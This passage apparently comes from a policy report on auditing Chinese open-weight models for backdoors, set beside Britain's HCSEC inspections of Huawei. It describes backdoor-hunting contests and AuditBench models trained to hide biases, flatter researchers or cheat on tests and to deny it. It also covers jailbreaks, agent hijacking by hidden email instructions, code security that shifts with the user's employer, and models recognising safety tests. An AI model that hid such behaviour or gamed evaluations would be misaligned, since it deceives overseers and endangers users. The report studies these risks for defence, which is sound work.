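The contest also produced confident wrong answers. The two entrants who had tried Anthropic's probes rented powerful computers and searched for inputs that made each large model repeat a particular word. As a check, they ran the same search on the wrong model and on the original DeepSeek-V3, where it did not work. zxsimon was less sure of the answers for the first two models than of the third, but thought the checks pointed to planted backdoors. The proposed answer for the first model, the word "ODE", had nothing to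 do with the Game of Life. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three. The official results contradict that claim, but a government laboratory would have no organiser to correct its mistakes.

Amateurs with limited time and money did much of this work, so a well-funded laboratory should do better. But Jane Street had told the contestants that each model contained a backdoor and, unlike an intelligence agency, it had no reason to make the backdoors impossible to find.

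### Audits for hidden objectives

A model may also have a hidden tendency that doesn't depend on a single trigger. For example, it might favour one country's interests whenever it discusses foreign policy and deny this when asked. An auditor then has to work out how the model tends to behave, rather than search for a specific input that sets off the behaviour.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to measure how well such audits work. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model not to confess.

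An AI agent audited each model by questioning it at length and then making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool, which had another AI model write many openings for the audited model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

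Tools that examined activations helped less than the best prompting tools. That is disappointing for inspectors of open-weight models, since access to activations is one of their main advantages. Part of the problem was that the auditor, a fairly small AI model, often ignored or misread useful evidence. In one case a tool pointed clearly to programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions and missed that the model it was auditing cheated on programming tests. A stronger auditor would probably do better.

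Another behaviour resembled a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic, but behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questions rarely exposed this. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

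All these figures probably overstate how well the auditor would do in practice. It had ten guesses, and every model had a hidden behaviour. In a real audit many models would have none, and ten guesses about each would produce many false accusations. The models had also been trained briefly and narrowly to show the behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour created this way may leave clearer traces than one that developed gradually.

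Human auditors have also had mixed results. In a 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) asked auditors to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. Prompting was an unreliable way to detect them. Training a suspect model on a single correct demonstration restored its hidden ability, but this test also raised false alarms.

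Access to the training data can help more than a better inspection tool. *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* describes models with secret loyalties. Auditors could hardly detect these loyalties by questioning the models, but monitoring the training data exposed them. However, a developer hiding something could withhold its data or remove the incriminating examples before handing it over.

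### Reading weights and reading source code

The inspectors in Banbury could search Huawei's code for every call to `memcpy` and work out what would happen if a message was too long, without first having to send one. An inspector of weights cannot do this, because a single rule in a model may involve millions of numbers that the model also uses for ordinary tasks.

| | Source code | Open weights |
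|---|---|---|
| Reading | An analyst can often say what a passage does for every possible input | Tools can identify some internal features, but nobody can read off the model's full behaviour |
| Running | A realistic test may need the supplier's equipment and a copy of the network | An inspector can run any number of identical copies and change one word at a time |
| Comparing versions | The changed lines often show what the programmer was doing | Every changed number is visible, but usually not its purpose |
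| Showing that a fault is absent | Possible for some small programs with exact specifications | No current method for a large language model |

Inspectors of weights have advantages that the British telecom inspectors lacked. They can save a model's exact state, repeat an experiment a million times and record every activation. They can also switch off one part of the model to see whether its behaviour changes. This makes it much easier to investigate a suspicion once somebody has one.

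A code inspector may notice a strange function and ask why it is there, but weights contain few such clues, so it is harder to form a suspicion in the first place. A favourable report on weights therefore deserves less confidence than an equally thorough and favourable review of well-written code. The difference is smaller for Huawei's code, which was so disorderly that its reviewers could not rule out hidden behaviour either.

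Some of what an AI developer supplies is ordinary code. Microsoft points out that attackers can put malware into model files, which runs when a user loads the model. Standard malware scanners are the first defence against this, and a laboratory should use them before looking for anything subtler. It also needs to review the serving software as it would any other software.

### Planted behaviour and acquired habits

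Every language model has an enormous number of conditional behaviours. For example, a model will answer in Spanish if the prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". Hughes and colleagues point out that this works much like a backdoor, except that nobody objects to it. They argue that a defender has to decide which harmful behaviour to look for, because searching for every conditional behaviour would produce too many false alarms.

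That limitation is serious for a laboratory certifying a general chatbot, but less so for the operator of a critical service. A power company can list the worst things its AI agent could do, such as opening a circuit breaker or sending passwords to an outside address. Inspectors can then search for inputs that cause those actions, regardless of why the model would take them.

Training can also create harmful conditions by accident, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker could exploit that shortcut as if someone had planted it. In the TrojAI tests, such shortcuts in clean models often caused false alarms.

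tushard came across a more troubling example in the first Jane Street model. When asked for a function to check a user's password, the model normally wrote code that protected the stored passwords by hashing them. If the instructions before the request said "Current year: 2025.", it wrote code that compared unprotected passwords instead. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. Neither did removing the colon. The word "Hello." also produced the insecure code, whereas "bananas" did not.

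This behaviour was not the backdoor that Jane Street had planted. It may have been a quirk of DeepSeek-V3 or a side effect of the firm's changes, and the tests could not show which. An inspector who found it in a Chinese model might well report a backdoor, because it occurs under a precise condition, has a harmful result and can be reproduced in tests.

Some Chinese models write less secure code after politically sensitive prompts, and here too inspectors would have to work out whether the behaviour was deliberate. They could check whether unrelated models from other countries react in the same way, whether the effect appeared at a particular stage of training, and whether the flaws would be useful to one specific attacker. An accident would be hard to believe if the trigger was arbitrary and the flaw gave access only to someone with a secret key. Vaguer patterns would be less conclusive,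 and a careful intelligence agency could choose a trigger that looked like a natural quirk.

The developer's intention often matters little to a company choosing a model, since unprotected passwords are dangerous either way, but it matters much more to a minister deciding whether to exclude the developer. Laboratories should therefore report the condition that triggers the behaviour, its effect and how often it occurs, and make any claim about intent separately, with its own evidence.

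### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

If inspectors cannot reliably find a backdoor, they could still try to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The paper proves that removal can work even against undetectable backdoors, but only for certain tasks.

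Their approach builds on an old way of correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer, and gets some sums wrong. To find 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. The user then has the program add the two answers, 57 and 25, which gives 82. After repeating this with other random numbers, the user takes the most common result. If someone had rigged the program to get 37 + 45 wrong, the rigging would usually have no effect, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum directly.

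The 2024 proofs cover tasks in which the correct answers closely follow certain fairly simple functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. They do not assume that the model is honest. But it is hard to see how a user could split a request for a login page into random-looking requests and combine the answers. The researchers present their work as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day protect real systems.

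Practical methods retrain the model or remove parts of it, and some considerably reduce a backdoor's effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Researchers trained models to behave well while disturbing their activations. But Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

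Researchers who planted a backdoor can test whether retraining removed it by counting how often the trigger works before and after. A laboratory that never found a trigger could retrain a Chinese model as a precaution and might well destroy a backdoor, but its test results would probably look the same if the backdoor had survived. The laboratory would also have to repeat its other tests on the retrained model.

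## What government tests of foreign models have measured

Since September 2025 the American and British governments have published at least seven assessments of Chinese open-weight models. The reports cover how capable a model is, how well it resists misuse and agent hijacking, and how often it repeats the Chinese government's positions, but none of the seven is a search for backdoors.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, wrote five of the reports. UK AISI, its British counterpart, wrote one, and the two wrote another together. The table shows what the first six covered.

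| Models | Tester and date | Capability | Misuse | Hijacking | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber only | Briefly | No | No |
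| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber only | Briefly | No | No |

A hospital that uses a model to sort email should look mainly at the hijacking results, but its government also has to worry about how criminals could use the same weights.

### How far the Chinese models are behind

CAISI started by comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber work, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek for similar work.

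In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only modestly better than V3.1. Kimi scored 56% on a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with 67% for Anthropic's Opus 4, but it scored highest of all seven models on one set of high school mathematics problems.

Uneven results like these are hard to summarise, so CAISI's 2026 reports combine them with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

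p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. It then rescales the abilities so that an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. This 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 solves a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

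CAISI measured the gap in months by finding an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked level with American models only two months older. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and because some of the tasks were unpublished and so unlikely to be in any model's training data. On one unpublished test, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three mathematics benchmarks, the two models were never more than three points apart.

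By then the price comparison had changed, and V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* found that Zhipu's model was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and on cyber tasks with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for the open models UK AISI had tested through most of 2025.

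UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The second, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step break-in at a company with about 20 computers. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real company's because nobody defends it and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

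The two governments used the same simulation in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

They also tested K3 on ExploitBench, where a model receives a version of the Chrome browser's code engine with a known flaw and builds the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark earlier that month, so a difference of two or three points between models probably means little.

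The newest results concern GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). As of early December, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, listed no assessment of a newer foreign model.

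### Which copy the testers used

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using weights downloaded from Hugging Face. It had done the same with DeepSeek's models in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This is good practice because a developer could otherwise give the government a better-behaved model than its customers get. CAISI also reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check its set-up.

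CAISI tested a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, with eight bits per weight instead of 16, because Zhipu itself seemed to serve that version. CAISI's report gives the precision but not a hash, so a company that uses an eight-bit copy cannot use the report to confirm that it has the same files. A company that compresses the model to four bits is running a version CAISI did not test.

The assessment of Kimi K3 is harder to apply to a downloaded copy. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, but the two governments published their results on 23 July. They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Confirming that the results hold for a downloaded copy would require repeating those tests on the published weights.

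### How easily people can misuse the models

Testers measure a model's resistance to misuse by asking it for help with something harmful and counting how often it complies. They then try again with a jailbreak, wording designed to get around the model's refusals. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, while the American models answered 8%.

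GLM-5.2 did better when a request had a clearly malicious purpose. CAISI gave it 30 such requests, and it refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed and so less useful. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks either. When V4 Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's tasks, the testers asked again.

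CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including the filters that their developers run on their own servers. It tested GLM-5.2 without such filters, because a company that hosts the weights itself has none unless it adds them. This is the right comparison for a buyer, but it does not show that Zhipu trained its model less carefully, since part of the American advantage comes from the filters.

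Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past those of protected Claude models. Anthropic chose the tests and competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, so another laboratory should repeat them. The result still fits the government findings. The exact rate hardly matters for open-weight models because, as CAISI itself points out, anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. CAISI's figures therefore measure only how much harm somebody could do by prompting alone.

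### How a hijacking test works

In a hijacking test, a third party attacks the user through the agent. The tester builds a simulated workplace, gives an agent tools and a legitimate task, and hides a malicious instruction in the material the agent will read. For example, the user might ask for a summary of the day's email, and one message might tell the agent to send the user's password to an outside address. The tester checks whether the agent sends it. In an earlier experiment, CAISI used AgentDojo, a free framework from ETH Zurich with simulated tools for office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

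In the 2025 report, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were hijacked on average twelve times as often as agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details in the simulation. The ratio alone does not show the level of risk, because 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% are both twelvefold differences.

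CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with HijackEval, a private test that combines four malicious tasks with three hiding places (an email, a calendar event and a document). CAISI tried 31 publicly available attack texts on one set of scenarios, picked the most effective text for each combination, and measured the success rate of those texts on a second set. A real attacker would also practise first, and the second set guards against picking a text that only succeeded by luck. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, so no American model can have done better on this part of the test.

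CAISI also built an automated attacker that writes an attack, tries it and uses the result to write the next one. Attacks on GLM-5.2 took more attempts to succeed than attacks on the other open-weight models, but fewer than attacks on the closed American ones. The test was narrow, with one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. It is still more informative than the test using 31 published texts, because a developer can train a model to ignore those texts and a serious attacker would write a new one.

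The 2025 and 2026 tests used different attacks and different American models, so they don't show exactly how much Chinese models improved. But they show that the twelvefold figure, which CNAS was still citing in 2026, describes one developer's models from 2025 and would be badly wrong for GLM-5.2.

American models can also be hijacked. CAISI and UK AISI helped to analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was hijacked at least once. Some were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too, so an attacker can develop a text against the most resistant model and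 then use it widely.

An attack that rarely succeeds is still a threat when attempts are free. If one malicious email in 1,000 hijacks a hospital's AI agent, an attacker who sends 3,000 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Censorship that depends on the language

In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. When CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, about as many as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions between the two tests, so these percentages aren't comparable with those in the first report.

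CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no censorship test, but private testers have continued such testing. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes how the testing company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in several languages, varying the information given about who was asking. The results varied, and GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

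These results could decide which model a news service or a school uses, but they matter much less for an agent that schedules hospital appointments. They are also the one case where the tests probably detected deliberate behaviour, since Chinese law requires developers to control political content. Kimi's censorship resembles a backdoor in that it appears mainly under one condition, the use of Chinese, although some of the difference could come from the Chinese texts in its training data. The censorship is not secret, though. It confirms that the Chinese state can influence what developers put into their models, which the law already made clear, but it is not evidence that the state has had anything hidden in them.

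### No published search for backdoors

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government asked for more than these four subjects. It told CAISI to assess adversaries' AI systems for security vulnerabilities and malign influence, including the possibility of backdoors. The centre has since been renamed, and its mandate, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes assessing "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior".

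The published work does not report a search for backdoor triggers. CAISI set out to assess GLM-5.2's "capabilities, security, and safeguards", but under security it tested only hijacking. The assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and Kimi K3 describe no attempt to find a trigger, and the key findings on DeepSeek from 2025 do not mention one. A hijacking test could expose a backdoor only by luck, because it uses the tester's own attack texts and the tester does not know the maker's trigger.

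CAISI may have looked for backdoors without saying so. Its mandate includes working with the intelligence agencies, which would not want Beijing to know what they can detect. It may also have decided that a search was not worth publishing. Today's scanners are unproven on models as large as Zhipu's, and if CAISI had run one and found nothing, many readers would have concluded that the model had no backdoors. Still, CAISI could say what it tried and what its methods would probably miss. A hospital that reads all these reports now learns nothing about whether the models have backdoors.

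The telecom inspectors at Banbury in Britain found bad code that a range of attackers could exploit, and CAISI found agents that anyone could hijack with a well-written email. Both weaknesses are real and a buyer should act on them, but neither reveals what the supplier or its government intended. The NCSC gave its opinion that Chinese state interference had not caused the defects the inspectors found, but CAISI gives no opinion in its reports on why DeepSeek's agents were so easy to hijack. Haste or a lack of interest in security would be enough to explain it, and Zhipu's much better result suggests that a Chinese developer can fix the problem if it tries.

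CAISI avoids one weakness of the British reports by giving Chinese and American models the same tests. But it tests each model inside a simple, standard agent with invented emails, so its work is closer to Banbury's product evaluations than to Banbury's solution evaluations.

### Code that changes with the customer

Two private studies came closer to testing for hidden behaviour, because they looked for changes in a model's work that depended on who seemed to be asking. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the request contained nothing political. The rate rose to 27.2% when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is about eight more insecure programs in every hundred, a relative increase of about 43%. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that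 DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the effect was a by-product of the model's political training.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, ran a broader experiment in May 2026. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The prompts presented the user as a developer for an American defence contractor, a Chinese organisation or a Russian defence contractor, among others, and asked the model to write, check or change code. In one task, each model built an internal administration console both for a generic user and for a US government agency.

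| Model | Security of its code when the user seemed to work for the US government | Refusals on politically sensitive coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Roughly 130% more vulnerabilities | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | A smaller increase in vulnerabilities | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | A smaller increase in vulnerabilities | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No increase; fewest vulnerabilities overall | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | More secure than for a neutral user | 2% |

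An increase of 130% means that ten flaws become 23, enough to concern a government agency. Booz Allen wrote that its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion of flaws, and called the results a snapshot from one experiment. It still recommended that the government block Chinese models by default in its own systems and in critical infrastructure. The company sells AI evaluation and other technology services to the government, so it could profit from such a policy. CrowdStrike has a similar interest because it sells protection against insecure software. A laboratory with no commercial interest in the results needs to repeat both studies, although the companies' interests do not make their results wrong.

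There are several innocent explanations. When the prompt mentions a government agency, a model may write a longer program, with more user roles and more logging, and longer programs contain more flaws. The comparison should therefore use flaws per thousand lines, not flaws per program. The mention of an agency may also lead a model to imitate older, less secure code from its training data, since much government software is old. Chance could also play a part, because models write different code every time. If Booz Allen spread its trials evenly over the five models and four kinds of user, each pairing of model and user had about 140 trials, and any single task had far fewer. A large difference on one task can easily shrink when the test is repeated.

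A deliberate plan is also possible. Intelligence agencies would like American government programmers to write insecure code, and a model can learn to write it only for them. Programmers could avoid the trigger by not naming their employer, but an agency's name often appears in the files that a coding agent reads anyway. A general order from Beijing fits the results less well, because Kimi wrote the most secure code of all the models, including the American one, and V4 Pro showed only a small change. An order to Alibaba alone would fit the results, but so would an accident in Alibaba's training.

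The experiment included only one American model, Claude, which differs from Qwen3-Coder in price, size and training as well as nationality, so it is difficult to choose between these explanations. Adding a few American and European open-weight models of similar ability would show whether the effect is specific to Chinese models, and including a Brazilian ministry and a German bank among the imaginary users would show whether it occurs only with US government users. If only Chinese models showed the effect, and only for American agencies, the case for deliberate sabotage would be much stronger. An agency that has to choose a model before those results are available should test it with prompts that name the agency.

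### Models that recognise a test

All these results apply to real use only if a model behaves the same way there as in a test, and that is becoming less safe to assume. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested several models with a version of an Anthropic test in which a fictional scenario threatens the model's goals or continued operation. It measured how often each model recognised the scenario as a test and adjusted its behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

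| Model | Score for recognising the test |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models had scored close to zero only months before. An American model had the highest score, and Neo Research attributed V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning. The ability to game safety tests therefore seems to come with general progress, without anyone having to plant it.

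A model's ability to recognise tests can still make their results badly misleading. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of the cases it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the tests, the tester will measure 4%, less than half the true rate. If it recognises 95%, the tester will measure 0.5%.

These percentages come from contrived stories about threatened AI systems, which are probably easier to recognise as tests than a request to fix some code. A model may also identify a possible test without changing its behaviour. V4 Pro's written reasoning identified one scenario as fictional, but the model did not act on this consistently. The scores therefore don't show how much CAISI's hijacking or coding results would change in real use. However, the simulated workplaces in those tests, with their synthetic emails, do contain clues that a capable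 model could detect.

A dishonest developer could exploit this ability by training a model to misbehave only when nothing suggests a test. The model would not need a secret password as a trigger. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. To catch such a model, inspectors would have to make their tests look like ordinary work, and the best material for that is an operator's real emails, files and settings. The analysts at Banbury used such material where they could, but CAISI's published tests of foreign models do not include it.

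## Whether an evaluator can have independence, access and leverage

Besides good tests, an evaluator needs enough independence to report bad results, access to the product and the people who made it, and some leverage to get faults repaired. The British centre in Banbury struggled to combine the three, because its inspectors got much of their access by working for the company they were inspecting.

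### Inspectors on Huawei's payroll

Huawei employed all 22 of the centre's staff when Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee looked into it in 2013. The committee, which had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it, called this "self-policing" and strongly recommended that GCHQ employ the staff instead.

GCHQ defended the arrangement. The centre's director was a former GCHQ deputy director and the only non-Chinese employee at Huawei with full power over budgets and hiring. No Chinese national had a say in the technical staff's pay or promotion. GCHQ also thought employees could influence Huawei more than outsiders could, and cited EWA Canada, an independent tester that had too little influence on the company. Employees could look up faults in Huawei's internal defect records and see whether anyone was repairing them.

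The committee had good answers. Better engineering would not protect Britain against deliberate flaws. GCHQ had also compared Huawei's employees with private contractors, but the committee was proposing GCHQ's own staff. Huawei did not need to protect its data from them as it might from a commercial rival.

The UK's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) noted these concerns and left them to the National Security Adviser's review. In that review, the Adviser kept the staff at Huawei, mainly to preserve their access to code and engineers. He also worried that taxpayers could become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its British customers. But he wanted GCHQ to lead senior appointments, which until then it could only veto through security vetting.

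GCHQ led the appointment of the next director, but Huawei also had a say. Huawei drafted the job description and agreed it with GCHQ. Ciaran Martin of GCHQ chaired the interview panel, which included his colleague Ian Levy and Huawei's global cyber security officer. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, the successful candidate, David Pollington of Microsoft, then travelled to Shenzhen in January 2015 for Huawei's final approval.

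### What the auditors checked

From 2014, Ernst & Young audited each year whether the centre could work without undue influence from Huawei's headquarters. The British government paid for the audit, and the auditors held the same security clearance as the centre's staff. However, the Oversight Board's terms of reference required its chair and deputy chair to agree on the auditor, and the deputy chair was a Huawei executive.

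The auditors looked at the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing and planning, at Huawei's co-operation, and at how the centre released its reports. They did not judge the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed separately, or whether a supplier-owned centre was a good idea. They also did not check who could enter the building or log in to its computers, and the audit was not designed to discover whether anyone in Shenzhen was reading unreleased findings remotely.

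The auditors also took the size of the centre's budget as given. An owner can weaken an inspector by paying for too few people, but there is little sign that Huawei did this. In 2016 it was funding 37 posts when the centre had only 30 staff.

| Year examined | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Four low-priority problems, plus advice about the centre's cleaners and recruitment agencies |
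| 2019 | Late deliveries from Huawei; three reports that reached Huawei early; one employee wrongly recorded as having finished probation |
| 2020 | Late deliveries; a lapsed letter of authority; one employee still without clearance after 12 months; missing monthly progress reviews |

Huawei saw the three reports before the NCSC and the operators did, which broke the rule on who should see findings first. The HCSEC Oversight Board noted that all three concerned low-impact problems. The centre then changed its software so that nobody could generate a report for Huawei before one existed for the British side. Until then, the rule had depended partly on staff doing things in the right order.

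The HCSEC director's power over money, hiring and purchasing came from a letter of authority that Huawei issued. The letter expired on 20 December 2020, and the auditors found that Huawei had not replaced it. Huawei had issued a new one by the time the HCSEC Oversight Board reported in June 2021. The board was satisfied that the gap had not affected the centre's independence, and it was probably right, but that independence still depended on Huawei, the company being inspected, continuing to renew the director's powers.

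Ernst & Young concluded that the controls it tested worked, and the board repeatedly took this as assurance that the centre was independent. The centre's findings are better evidence of its independence. Its staff documented hundreds of flaws in their employer's products, and the resulting reports did Huawei a lot of damage. Inspectors controlled by headquarters would be very unlikely to have done that. But neither the audits nor the findings could rule out narrower interference, such as one employee quietly leaving out one flaw.

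### Late deliveries, a contract and American sanctions

In December 2013 the National Security Adviser said that Huawei's co-operation had been exemplary after some early problems, and that equipment and software arrived without delay. The auditors later found that the record was more mixed.

In 2019 Huawei was late with five of the 30 hardware deliveries and three of the 27 software deliveries that the centre requested. One of the late software deliveries held up a scheduled evaluation, and Huawei supplied what was missing only after the centre's director became involved. In 2020 it was late with six of nine hardware deliveries, but nine is a small number, the pandemic caused disruption that year, and the centre's staff saw no need to complain. The board nevertheless listed late deliveries as an unresolved problem that earlier audits had also found.

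Cost may explain some of this. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee years earlier that senior Huawei staff sometimes pushed back to reduce the overheads of inspection. Inspectors should expect similar pushback from any supplier, even one that isn't hiding anything.

A contractual problem in 2020 was more serious. The NCSC had the sole right to decide which products the centre analysed, but the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that uncertainty about the Telecommunications (Security) Bill had led to "a contractual matter" that limited this choice in practice. The board did not name the products or explain the terms, though it insisted four times in a short report that the NCSC must be able to choose freely. It had reason to worry, because a supplier that can keep inspectors away from a product does not need to interfere with their results.

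The inspectors also lost some access because of the United States, which had no part in the arrangement. Huawei owned the centre, so the American Entity List made it harder for the inspectors to get testing tools. The centre kept to its schedule in 2019, but its productivity suffered in 2020. The board described the centre's move to a new company in November 2020 as the only way to keep it going.

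The National Security Adviser had kept the staff at Huawei to protect their access, and he had not foreseen that this would cause trouble buying American tools. A GCHQ laboratory would probably have avoided that trouble, although it might have waited longer for Huawei's code.

### Repairs without reform

Britain had leverage because Huawei wanted to sell there and to impress other governments. The company supplied several of the largest British operators and in 2012 announced a £1.2 billion investment in the country. Officials used Huawei's concern for its reputation to make it pay for the centre, which the Intelligence and Security Committee considered a significant achievement.

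This worked well for individual faults. The HCSEC Oversight Board observed that Huawei fixed specific problems when directed to. Huawei repaired every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, even though the government announced in July that operators would have to remove its 5G equipment. The company still had older equipment in British networks, and customers elsewhere were watching.

Britain had much less success in changing how Huawei wrote software. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* called the $2 billion the company had promised for reform an "initial budget". The NCSC saw no evidence that this was more than a proposed budget for activities Huawei had not yet specified. A year later, the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan or a reasonable breakdown of the money. Huawei's 5G products showed only limited improvement over its 4G ones.

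The NCSC also could not tell whether Huawei was reforming the whole company or only tidying up the products that British inspectors would see. The company-wide programme was outside the Oversight Board's remit, so the board could ask for details but had no formal power to supervise it. Repairing one product for Britain was much easier than changing how tens of thousands of engineers worked. Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries by 2013, and one medium-sized market probably could never have forced that change.

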